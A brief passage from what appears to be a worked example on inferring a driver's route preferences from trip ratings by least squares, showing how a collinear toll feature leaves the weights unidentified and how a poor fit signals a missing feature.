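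When tolls are added to the feature list, the true weights fit the ratings, but so do others. The toll is always half the length of fast road, so (0.5,1,0), (1,1,−1) and (0,1,1) all fit perfectly. One more rating is enough to identify the true weights. The driver gives a rating of 2 to a trip of 2 km on toll-free fast road, so the weight on fast road must be 1 and the weight on tolls must be −1.

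If the learner receives that rating but still ignores tolls, least squares again gives unique weights, about (0.57, 0.98), and the learner still chooses C after the tolls are removed. But the fit is no longer perfect. It underrates the toll-free trip by 0.85, about three times its next largest error, which suggests that the feature list is incomplete.
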